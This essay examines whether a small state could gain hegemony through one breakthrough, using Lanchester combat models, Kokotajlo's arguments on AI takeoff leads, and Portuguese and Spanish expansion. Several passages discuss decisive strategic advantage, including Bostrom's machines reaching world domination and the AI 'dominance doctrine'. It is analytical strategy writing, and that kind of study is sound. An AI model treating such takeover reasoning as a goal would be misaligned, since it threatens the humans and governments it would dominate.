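# Could a technological breakthrough make a small state a hegemon? The argument and the historical record

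## What would it mean for a small state to gain hegemony through one invention?

Hegemony is one state's lasting ability to decide the main political questions for other states, in a region or across the world, even against their will. Those questions include which alliances a country may join, how far it may arm and on what terms it trades. The ancient Greeks used the word for the dominance of one city-state over others. Scholars of international relations distinguish hegemony from empire because an empire governs its subjects' internal affairs, while a hegemon steers other states' foreign affairs and mostly leaves their domestic government alone.

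Large, rich states are the obvious candidates for hegemony, because armies require people and money. But a technological breakthrough might allow a state with few people and a modest economy to build a weapon or machine that no rival could resist, and so force much larger countries to do as it wished. Whether that is possible depends a good deal on what counts as hegemony, because an invention can win a small state many advantages that fall short of it.

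### Resisting a larger state and ruling one

Victory in war is the most visible of these lesser prizes. Israel has beaten more numerous Arab opponents with modern weapons and new tactics. In *The Implications of the Technological Trends in Military on the Defence*, Česnakas (2019) concludes from this only that technological supremacy over less advanced but far more numerous enemies gives a small power security. Česnakas teaches at Lithuania's military academy and writes about countries that fear occupation, so he focuses on security. Israel's victories did not let its governments choose who ruled in Cairo or Damascus.

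A state can also deter, which means ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it could gain. North Korea's nuclear weapons make invading the country extremely dangerous, but its leaders have no say in who governs South Korea.

Bargaining leverage goes further because it gets other governments to act. A country that is the only good source of some machine or mineral can demand something in return for it, perhaps a tariff cut or a promise of protection. But the buyer may refuse and accept the consequences, and governments tend to refuse demands that threaten their independence. Control of a trade route works in much the same way. From the fifteenth century until 1857, Danish kings collected a toll from ships entering and leaving the Baltic. Merchants from much larger countries paid it, but their rulers continued to choose their own wars and allies.

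To resist a larger state, a small one has to deter a single act, invasion. To rule larger states, it has to make their governments do things they would rather not do, on one issue after another, for years. A weapon that only destroys is much better suited to resistance, because a threat to burn a rival's capital is believable from a government about to lose its country but much less so in a dispute over tariffs. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly suggests that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, possibly including safety from any attack, existing or future.

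### What counts as small

Both Česnakas and Francis Domingo, in INSS's *The RMA Theory and Small States* (2014), use Miriam Elman's 1995 definition of a small state. Such a state can do little to affect a great power's security or to threaten one directly, and has only a "limited capacity" to defend itself if an equally motivated great power attacks. This definition works well for most purposes but badly for this question, because a country that built an irresistible weapon would stop being small as soon as the weapon worked. By definition, then, no small state could ever become a hegemon.

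It is better to define a small state by what it starts with, namely a population and output that are a small fraction of its rivals'. The term is relative to the period and the region, so Israel is small compared with the United States but has a large economy compared with Lebanon.

The gaps in population and output are now wide. Israel has about 10 million people and Singapore about 6 million, and each produces about 600 billion dollars a year. The United States has about 340 million people and an output of around 30 trillion dollars, roughly fifty times that of either. China has 1.4 billion people, about 140 times as many as Israel, and an economy more than thirty times as large. Česnakas, writing in the late 2010s, put the American defence budget at about 600 billion dollars, roughly Israel's entire annual output today, with a third of it going to research, testing and the purchase of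 new systems.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual name to an invention, or set of inventions, that could overcome such gaps. He called it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder to achieve "complete world domination". He was thinking mainly of machines, but *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the book, describes his argument as allowing governments and people to compete for that advantage too.

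Later writers have defined the phrase more precisely, but in different ways. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) equates it with having an effective response to every possible move by one's opponents. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, follow a forthcoming work by Coates in defining it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Pimpale's definition, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, is narrower and requires the holder to be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. The holder must also plausibly have the political will to do so.

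Pimpale's version suits a small state best because it does not require the holder to govern anyone at first. A country of ten million that could freeze its rivals' research would have time to grow. His condition that the holder be willing to use the advantage also matters. Bostrom separated having the advantage from being willing to use it, but Pimpale objects that a method its owner would never use can hardly count as an advantage. He gives the example of a germ that kills 99 per cent of humanity, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democratic nation would not.

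A state might dominate its own region and still be unable to coerce a distant nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes two levels of advantage. Some new weapons, such as next-generation drones and cyberweapons that wreck a country's infrastructure, could give a state sweeping advantages but leave an opponent's nuclear deterrent intact. A "strategic monopoly" on power would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will. Weapons of the first kind might be enough to dominate neighbours that have no nuclear arms and no nuclear-armed protector, but worldwide hegemony would require a strategic monopoly.

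Any such advantage is also relative to the other side, as *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) stresses, and to the strength its holder already has. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atom bombs. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, found that plausible, but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world and that any small group involved would have struggled to do the same.

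### The five links

For one invention to make a small state a hegemon, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The state gets the capability before anyone else.
2. It keeps the capability from others.
3. It turns the capability into superior forces.
4. It turns superior forces into control over what other states do.
5. It consolidates its position before the others adapt.

Modest doubts about each of the five steps make the whole argument much less likely to hold. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about one time in six. These numbers are only illustrative, and a believer in the breakthrough would reject the assumption that every step is doubtful. Believers think a large enough technical advantage makes the later steps close to certain, so the only real hurdle is getting there first. Much of the disagreement over the claim is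 about whether a technical advantage can have that effect.

A state's lead in a technology can be measured in years. The state has a technological monopoly while it is the only one with a working version. Česnakas points out that great powers can pay for research across the whole range from fundamental science to applications, whereas a small country, even with huge investments, can go deep only in particular fields. A small state therefore has to bet early on the right field.

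To remain a hegemon, a small state would have to keep its advantage despite diffusion, the spread of a capability to others by copying, purchase, theft or independent invention. Suppose a country exports a new drone to a friendly army. A rival buys one through a middleman, takes it apart and has its own factory running two years later. Even without the purchase, the rival's engineers would know from the first news reports that such a drone can be built. Česnakas expects any technological advantage to be short-lived now, because technologies spread extremely fast, firms spy on one another and research budgets keep growing.

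Secrecy slows diffusion, but a government cannot threaten rivals with a capability they don't know about. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after their owner reveals them, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret, such as a hidden drone swarm. A government can threaten to use the first kind and may never have to fire a shot, but it has to use the second kind to benefit from it. A small state that would rather rule by threat than by constant war must therefore reveal what it has, and rivals can then start working on an answer.

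**Building the forces.** A state with a working prototype must still mass-produce it and train its armed forces to fight with it. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Small armed forces may well find it easier to reorganise than large ones, but small states may find mass production harder. Česnakas quotes a judgement that Israeli makers of unmanned aircraft have very advanced technology but may lack the scale to compete on the world market.

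In the meantime, rivals will look for countermeasures, which are tactics, weapons or policies that reduce the value of a capability without copying it. An opponent with a strong enough jammer can bring down or misdirect a drone that needs a radio link to its pilot, even without knowing how to build a drone. Unlike diffusion, countermeasures remain possible even when the way a weapon is made stays perfectly secret, as long as opponents can see what it does.

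Superior forces can destroy an army quickly, but the victor still has to make the population obey. Česnakas notes that technical prowess is less evident against guerrillas, who have no clear chain of command and are hard to tell from civilians. A small state would also need inspectors, police and garrisons in countries with many times its population, unless local rulers or machines did that work for it.

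A nuclear power with second-strike capability is a harder obstacle, because its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. Even if an attacker destroys every air base and missile silo in a country, the crew of one missile submarine at sea can still destroy several of the attacker's cities. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates the standoff between two sides with such forces to the late 1950s. In Pimpale's account, a new technology might end the standoff, but the attacker has to defeat at least one of three conditions: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, their weapons must survive to carry it out, and the damage must be of a kind that the attacker minds.

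A small state would gain little from nearly defeating nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, said a first strike that is 95 per cent effective leaves the stakes unchanged. If the target has 300 warheads, fifteen would remain. A large country might survive fifteen nuclear explosions in some form, but a country whose people live in three or four cities would not, so a small state would need a more nearly perfect first strike than a large one. Winter-Levy also grants that deterrence does not rule out coercion, so one nuclear power might still gain leverage over another, though that falls well short of control.

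**Consolidating in time.** Consolidation means turning a temporary advantage into territory, allies, wealth or institutions that outlast it. A state with a five-year monopoly on a weapon might use those years to annex a mining region, or to write a treaty that bars everyone else from building the weapon and sets up inspections to enforce the ban. Meanwhile, other governments will be balancing, which means arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening state. Three neighbours who have quarrelled for decades may share radar data and pool their air forces once a fourth has missiles that none of them can stop. A small state is badly placed for this contest because its rivals are already larger and can combine against it.

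Rivals may also start a preventive war, one meant to stop a state from becoming stronger later. Such a war can keep the small state from completing its invention. Patell and Guest, who write about fears of American power, warn that rivals could attack merely because they believe a decisive advantage is coming, even if that advantage is technically impossible. They add that rivals who expect to catch up have less reason to attack. Slow diffusion therefore puts the leader at greater risk, because rivals have more reason to strike early if they expect its monopoly to last.

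### Why the question has come up now

Writers on AI who expect superintelligence, or at least take it seriously, have revived the idea of a single decisive capability. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some think it could arrive through an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress that begins when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in such a period "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage and calls the wider belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise everybody else's defences the "dominance doctrine".

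The doctrine holds that automated research would make the leader's advantage grow by itself, so rivals could not catch up. The AI systems doing this research would also design weapons and help run them at scale, and the leader would use those weapons, or the threat of them, to shut down all other AI programmes. Patell and Guest reply that it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, since the capabilities are speculative and the holder would still have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level.

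According to Lawfare, Aschenbrenner argues that reaching superintelligence first would give the United States or China an advantage that determines global hegemony. Both are very large states, but if a head start of months can outweigh everything else, population and economic output should matter much less than they used to. The argument should then extend to a small country with the right researchers and enough compute, meaning the chips and running time needed to train and operate AI systems.

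## How large an advantage would make resistance futile?

Believers in a decisive capability assume that a large enough technical advantage would make fighting pointless for rivals. Military analysts have tried to estimate the advantage needed by asking how much quality makes up for a given shortage of numbers. Some writers on AI instead measure the advantage in years, asking how far ahead a state would have to be before the rest of the world combined could not stop it.

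### Numbers against quality

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, set out the best-known calculation in 1914, in a series of articles on military aircraft. He argued that a larger army cannot easily use its extra men in a hand-to-hand fight, because each swordsman faces roughly one opponent while the others wait behind. But soldiers with rifles can all fire at once, and several can aim at the same target.

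Under Lanchester's linear law, which applies to hand-to-hand fighting, an army's fighting strength is its number of units multiplied by the effectiveness of each unit. This law also covers blind shelling of an area, because a larger force in the same space gives the shells more to hit. Under his square law, which applies to aimed fire, fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units.

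MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the square law in a few lines. Let R and G be the numbers of red and green units, and let r and g be how many enemies each red and each green unit destroys in one unit of time. Red then loses gG units in that time and green loses rR:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units, and red wins. If it is negative, green wins.

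Suppose a small state has 1,000 units and its enemy has 10,000. Under the linear law, the small army needs 10 times the enemy's effectiveness per unit to match it. Under the square law it needs 100 times, because 10,000 squared is 100 million and 1,000 squared is one million. If the small army's units are 20 times as effective, the two laws predict different winners. Under the linear law, it destroys 20 enemy units for each one it loses, so it destroys all 10,000 and loses half its own force. Under the square law, the large army destroys it and has about 8,900 units left.

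Under the square law, a small army is at a severe disadvantage because it has fewer units firing and each of them attracts more fire. Lanchester illustrated this with the machine gun. If one gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen, it takes 250 gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 found by dividing 1,000 by 16. The enemy aims at each gunner the fire it would otherwise spread over four riflemen, so he survives only a quarter as long.

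With an advantage of exactly 100 times, the small state in this example would destroy the enemy army but lose its own. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that two forces of exactly equal strength destroy each other, so an army facing twice its own numbers needs more than four times the enemy's effectiveness to hold out. In the battle of 1,000 against 10,000, the small army would need about 200 times the enemy's effectiveness to finish with 700 units, which the state would need if it wanted to rule its neighbours afterwards.

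Both sides can also try to change which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen at long range, where neither side can aim at individuals. The linear law holds, and the gunners win because each is worth 16 riflemen, giving them a strength of 1,600 against 1,200. But if the riflemen charge and lose half their men on the way, 600 of them arrive at a range where everyone can aim. The square law then applies, and their strength is 360,000 (600 squared) against the gunners' 160,000 (16 times 100 squared). The riflemen beat a better weapon without new equipment, but lose more than half their men.

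A small state gains most by fighting its enemies one at a time. MacKay shows that, under the square law, splitting an enemy into equal parts and fighting them in turn divides its strength by the number of parts. A state with ten neighbours, each with an army the size of its own, would need 100 times their effectiveness if they fought together but only 10 times if it fought them one at a time. An alliance among the neighbours would raise the required advantage tenfold, even if their weapons did not improve.

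MacKay also gives a reason why a very advanced force might escape the square law for a while. When a few highly effective units face a huge army, they can find targets everywhere, while most of their opponents cannot bring their weapons to bear. If each of the 1,000 units in the example is 50 times as effective as an enemy unit, they lose under the ordinary square law. When MacKay changes the equations to reflect the shortage of targets for the larger army, the 1,000 cut the enemy from 10,000 to about 820 by the time they have lost half their own number. They would win from there even if the square law then applied. With a smaller advantage, they could win the early fighting and still lose the battle.

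### How well the laws fit real battles

The most successful test used the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. In 1954 J. H. Engel compared the square law with daily records of American troop numbers on the island and found that they agreed. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that a 2022 re-analysis gave the square law an R² of 0.994, so it accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the data. But the linear law had an R² of 0.903, and a logarithmic version, in which an army's losses depend on its own size, had one of 0.941. Because all three laws fit the data well, this one battle is weak evidence for any of them.

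The laws fit large land battles less well. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* tested all three on two of the largest battles of the Second World War. None fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others, and with suitable coefficients they all gave about the same result. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties, found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. For the American Civil War, *Combat Models and Historical Data* found some support for equations of this type, but also problems.

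The Dupuy Institute (2018), which studies combat data, describes a broader test by a researcher named Willard, who examined how the ratio of casualties in past battles varied with the ratio of army sizes. If each battle is a mixture of small fights, some obeying one law and some the other, the exponent linking the two ratios should lie between 0 and 1. Willard's estimates ran from −0.27 to −0.87, mostly around −0.5. A negative exponent means that, other things being equal, the larger army lost more men than the smaller one, which contradicts both laws. At −0.5, an army four times as large as its opponent would lose twice as many men, but half as large a share of its force.

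Lanchester expected his square law to work especially well in the air, where every gunner aims at a particular machine. Horwood, MacKay and Price examined several air campaigns and found that air combat does not follow it. In their data the result depends on which side is attacking, a factor the basic equations leave out.

MacKay finds the poor fits unsurprising. The equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and armies fighting that way rarely keep good records. Good records tend to cover a string of separate small engagements instead. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) puts more weight on chance, which makes real battles diverge from any equation of this kind.

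Some analysts have therefore modeled fighting strength as effectiveness per unit multiplied by the number of units raised to a power, which they estimate from data. The power is 1 in the linear law and 2 in the square law. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, the figures from which imply a power of 0.7. The table gives the effectiveness per unit that a smaller force would need to match a larger one.

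| Enemy's advantage in numbers | Power of 0.7 | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.6 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10 to 1 | 5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 50 to 1 | 15 times | 50 times | 2,500 times |

The bottom row corresponds roughly to the gap in output between Israel and the United States. An advantage of 15 times per unit is within the range of past inventions, if Lanchester's figure for the machine gun is fair, but 2,500 times is far beyond it. The historical evidence favours the lower columns, but it comes mostly from battles between armies with broadly similar technology, so it may be a poor guide to a battle between very unequal ones.

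Lanchester's equations also run until one side has nobody left, but real armies stop fighting long before that. *Combat Models and Historical Data* models the chance of winning purely from each side's ability to keep fighting after losing a given fraction of its men. An army that breaks at 10 per cent losses is far easier to defeat than one that fights on at 50 per cent. Whether resistance is futile therefore depends partly on how much the weaker side will endure, which better weapons alone do not determine.

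### Measuring the advantage in years

A comparison of units also needs a figure for their effectiveness, which nobody has for weapons that do not yet exist. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, measured the advantage in time instead. In a soft takeoff, AI progress is fast but continuous and spread across many projects. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described such a future as "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and many people concluded that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's description but argued that there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

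Kokotajlo proposed rating countries by their ability to make war, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. A player rated d points above an opponent has a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning, so a player with a 400-point lead wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and that Poland stood at least 400 above Luxembourg. He put the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would have given them roughly a 15 per cent chance of winning.

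The same scale can be used to hypothetically match countries from different periods. Kokotajlo suggested that Germany in 1939 would have stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. More generally, he claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world as it had been 30 years earlier.

His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought that one ship of a new type could often defeat an entire fleet of the old. Modern planes in a dogfight could keep shooting down aircraft 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to colonial conquests, and argued that any great power of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in its way.

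Kokotajlo then adjusted the 30 years for faster progress. If progress runs 10 times faster, 30 years' worth takes three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, it takes 0.3 years, or less than four months. So a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give its holder the same advantage that a 30-year lead would have given an industrial power.

The conversion depends on the 30-year figure, which cannot be tested directly against history. Kokotajlo noted that in the industrial era several leading nations always kept one another in check, so none was ever 30 years ahead of the rest. The ratings are also his guesses, and he wrote that he was no historian. A 400-point gap still leaves the weaker side about one chance in eleven of winning, which a government facing the loss of its independence might well take. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would require a gap of about 800 points.

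The conversion also assumes that production and training become 100 times faster, along with research. A state that is four months ahead in research gains little if its factories need two years to build the new weapon and its army needs another year to learn to use it.

### Germany in 1910

One critic took up the German example and argued that an army sent from 1939 back to 1910 would win battles at first, but its tanks would soon run out of petrol. Germany in 1939 depended on foreign trade, including supplies from the Soviet Union, and the Russia of 1910 could not have provided the same goods. Germany had too little fuel and munitions in reserve to finish a conquest of western Europe, and the Europe of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the right kinds to keep the campaign going.

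Kokotajlo replied that Germany would conquer western Europe before its own economy collapsed and then use the captured industry, or else reorganise its own economy within a year or two. The critic answered that the captured industry could not supply what a 1939 army needed, and Kokotajlo granted that the critic might be right. The critic also cited the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 as close to a real 30-year gap, since the Afghans' serious weapons mostly dated from the war against the Soviet Union that ended in 1989, but America still failed politically there.

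The objection is stronger for a small state. Germany had around 80 million people and one of the world's largest industrial economies, while a country of six or ten million imports much of what its armed forces use. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's 30-year figure came from the largest countries, which already made up a sizeable fraction of the world, and that anything smaller would need a longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed that size mattered. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about 1970.

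By his guess, a very small state might need a lead of 100 years at the old pace of progress, and 50 might not be enough. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, that 100-year lead would shrink to between one and 10 years. Even the guess about 1920 seems generous. Estonia has about 1.3 million people and no fighter aircraft of its own, and it buys its missiles abroad. In 1920 it could buy neither replacements nor the electronic parts to make them, so it would have to win with the weapons it already had.

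### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

Kokotajlo also had to explain how anyone could get years ahead when the rest of the world does far more research. He used a toy model in which projects discover ideas and either publish or hoard them. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leading project has 100 secret ones, and twenty other projects have 50 each. Together the others hold ten times as many secrets as the leader, but each can use only 1,050 ideas while the leader can use 1,100. If projects with more ideas discover new ones faster, the gap between the leader and any single rival grows.

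Hoarding fails if secrets leak or if a project needs to sell its inventions to survive. Kokotajlo doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions that change slowly. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but he thought secrets leak much more easily from an entire economy than from one AI project. A project might also survive without selling its inventions. The AI company DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

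Some months later, Kokotajlo found a mistake in this argument. The toy model measures a lead in ideas, while the claim about 3 to 0.3 years measures it in time. Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader is three years ahead. The leader then has 300 ideas that nobody else has. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. The leader is still 300 ideas ahead, but its rivals can now produce those ideas ten times faster.

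He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car always passes each point three seconds after the first. This represents projects that hoard everything and rely on their own discoveries. If only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas are its own and the rest are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars and providing most of their acceleration. The distance between them then grows a little, while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

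A leader that contributes only a small part of world progress would therefore find it very hard to keep a three-year lead as that progress accelerates. Kokotajlo judged it almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century. He said his original argument was wrong, but still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a project that had one.

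A reader replied that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, not the shrinking lead in time. Kokotajlo thought this possible and admitted that his model was crude. Even if the reader is right, the leader still needs a large enough lead in ideas. A thirty-year lead at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, as is a three-year lead at 1,000 a year. If winning takes a lead of 3,000 ideas, a leader with 300 has a tenth of what it needs at either rate.

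Faster research does let a leader build up a large stock of secrets before they leak. Suppose that a secret lasts three years, however fast research goes, and that the leader makes 10 per cent of the world's discoveries and hides them all. If the world produces 100 ideas a year, the leader holds 30 secrets at any time. At 1,000 ideas a year it holds 300, and at 10,000, which is 100 times the original pace, it holds 3,000. A small state that made 1 per cent of the discoveries would hold only 300 even at that pace. These figures are invented, and they overstate the leader's advantage because they ignore the secrets that its rivals keep from it.

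The answer therefore depends mainly on whether secrets last as long when research speeds up, and on how much of the world's research the leader does. Kokotajlo agreed that slow-moving espionage would help the leader but did not know whether it would help enough. He guessed that if a single company did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. Another reader doubted that ideas mattered most. He said that in the age of battleships a better design brought little lasting advantage, because every country with the shipyards switched to the new type and the race began again.

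### Major powers and smaller bodies

Christiano's position was closer to Kokotajlo's than Kokotajlo had expected. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. He did not think a smaller body, such as a company, could do the same.

His reason was that if progress depends on computers, energy and other things that money buys, a project that outspends everyone else must already account for a large share of world spending. A project that hoards its inventions also gives up the income from selling them, so it falls behind competitors that sell theirs and reinvest the profits. Kokotajlo answered that investors might cover the losses for a few years, and later suggested that a government could tax a booming economy to pay for a secret project.

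A small state can do that too, since it can collect taxes and has police to guard its secrets and an army to use them. But it can tax only its own economy, and the economies of Israel and Singapore are each about a fiftieth the size of the American one.

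## Have small states ever dominated much larger ones through technology?

Lanchester's laws and Kokotajlo's thirty years are two ways to estimate how large an advantage a small state would need. European expansion provides real cases, in which countries of modest size with better ships, steel or engines encountered much larger populations. The most relevant are Portugal in the Indian Ocean, Spain in Mexico and Peru, the Dutch Republic in the seventeenth century, and Britain during and after its industrial revolution.

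The four were not equally small. The table uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's population estimates, and its last column shows how many people would make up the same share of the world's population today.

| State | Population | Share of the world | Same share today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 1500 | 1 million | 0.2% | 19 million |
| Spain, 1500 | 7 million | 1.6% | 130 million |
| Dutch Republic, 1700 | 2 million | 0.3% | 26 million |
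| United Kingdom, 1820 | 21 million | 2.0% | 170 million |

Israel and Singapore each have a smaller share of the world's population than any of these did. A country with the share Britain had then would now have more people than Russia.

### Portugal in the Indian Ocean

Portugal is the closest match to a modern small state. When Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, there were roughly a hundred Indians for every Portuguese. Yet in 1509 the Portuguese destroyed a fleet from Mamluk Egypt off Diu, in north-west India. Their governor, Afonso de Albuquerque, then captured three of the ports on which Asian trade depended: Goa, on India's west coast, in 1510; Malacca, on the strait between Malaya and Sumatra, in 1511; and Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, in 1515. The fortress he built at Hormuz gave Portugal control of the Strait of Hormuz for over a century, according to World History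 Encyclopedia's *Estado da India*.

The main Portuguese advantage was a sailing ship sturdy enough to carry heavy guns. In 1500 the king ordered his commander to avoid close quarters and use artillery alone to make hostile ships surrender. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, describe how this worked in 1502, when 18 Portuguese ships met about 90 Indian ones off the Malabar coast. The Portuguese sailed through the Indian fleet in a line, firing their broadsides as they passed. Their gunners reloaded quickly from pre-measured bags of powder, and the line turned round and made another pass. The Indian ships also carried many guns, but these were small and did no structural damage, and the Portuguese came away almost unhurt.

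Within six years the Portuguese were facing better opponents. At Chaul in March 1508, a fleet of Mamluk, Gujarati and Keralan ships with artillery beat a Portuguese squadron that was short of gunpowder. The Portuguese won at Diu eleven months later, and historians disagree about why. De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, calls the battle a good example of superior Portuguese gunnery at sea. Subrahmanyam and Parker think the Mamluks lost mainly because their allies from Diu abandoned them. The Portuguese had lost at Chaul with much the same weapons, so gunnery alone can't explain the outcome. The Mamluk state was also close to collapse by then, as AramcoWorld notes.

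On land the Portuguese had little technical advantage, because Indian armies already used steel swords and firearms. Both sides had artillery at Goa in 1510, and in 1513 Albuquerque told his king that Goa made better iron guns than Germany. When he tried to retake a fort near the city in 1512, his ships' guns had little effect on it. He won with infantry who had drilled with pikes and handguns in the formations used in the Italian wars. In 1513 he failed to capture Aden, which would have given Portugal control of the entrance to the Red Sea.

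A stand-off near Broach in 1547 shows how much the Portuguese depended on their ships. Governor João de Castro landed about 1,800 men from 120 small vessels to fight the sultan of Gujarat, who had around 5,000 men with cavalry, field artillery and elephants. The Gujaratis retreated and the Portuguese chased them until Castro realised the sultan was drawing them away from the river. He marched his men back to the landing place and waited, but the sultan would not attack them there. In de Jesus's account, both commanders knew that Portuguese superiority disappeared once the troops left their boats.

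Portugal still gained a good deal from its command of the sea. Its officials made merchant ships buy a pass called a cartaz, and Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce* puts the duties on their cargoes at 6 to 10 per cent. This was in effect a toll, much like the one Danish kings charged at the mouth of the Baltic, but Portugal could not fully enforce it. Merchants from Kerala kept trading with the Red Sea in defiance of the patrols, and the sultanate of Aceh, in Sumatra, revived its pepper exports with the help of Ottoman weapons. Portugal never controlled much more than half of the spice trade, according to Macmillan.

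The international relations scholar Jason Sharman, the most prominent sceptic about European military superiority, thinks that even this success owed little to better technology. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019) he argues that Europeans won the sea largely by default, because the great land powers of Asia were mostly indifferent to it. According to London Review Bookshop's summary, he also cites disease in the Americas and European deference to strong Asian and African states. De Jesus agrees with Sharman's main point but calls the claim about Asian indifference too simple, since local sultans welcomed merchants and looked after them. He accepts, however, that few Asian states apart from China had a navy.

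Division among their opponents helped the Portuguese from the start. In 1504 about 130 Portuguese held Cochin against an attack by its rival Calicut. Chroniclers put the attacking force at 80,000 men, but a more critical estimate is 5,000 at most, and the ruler of Cochin's own small army fought alongside the Portuguese. Later Portuguese governors allied with the Hindu empire of Vijayanagara against the sultanate of Bijapur, and used Bijapur's need for imported sulphur and horses as leverage in peace talks.

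The neighbours eventually combined in 1570 and 1571, when Bijapur, Ahmadnagar and several smaller states besieged Goa, Chaul and two other fortresses at about the same time. The coalition failed to remove the Portuguese, who held Chaul with small reinforcements sent by sea and may have bribed their way out of the siege. So Portugal's ships were good enough for a country of a million people to keep a chain of forts on the coast of a hostile continent, but not to govern its interior, which Portuguese commanders seldom tried to do.

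### The Portuguese in China

The Portuguese fared much worse against China, which was united and had its own navy. From July to September 1521, a Ming fleet besieged Portuguese ships at Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong. The Portuguese had much better guns, but the siege went badly for them. Balfour (1970) writes that three ships escaped in a thunderstorm and that everyone else died. When another Portuguese expedition arrived in the summer of 1522, a Ming fleet of 80 vessels quickly damaged it heavily with cannon fire, according to The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen*.

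According to the historian Tonio Andrade, cited in Gunn (2024), any gap in firepower that remained in 1522 was much smaller than the year before. The Chinese had captured Portuguese guns and copied them. But copying cannot fully explain Portugal's failure, because the Ming had already won the first battle with inferior weapons. The Portuguese who settled at Macau in the 1550s had permission from Ming officials and paid rent.

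### Spain in Mexico and Peru

Spain's conquests went much further. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Spain consolidated these conquests and ruled both regions for nearly three centuries.

Spain was not a small state by the definition used here. It had about seven million people, the Inca empire had perhaps ten million, and estimates for central Mexico range from about five million to 25 million. But the Spanish expeditions were tiny (Cortés first took fewer Europeans to Mexico than Castro took to Broach), and a much smaller country could have paid for them.

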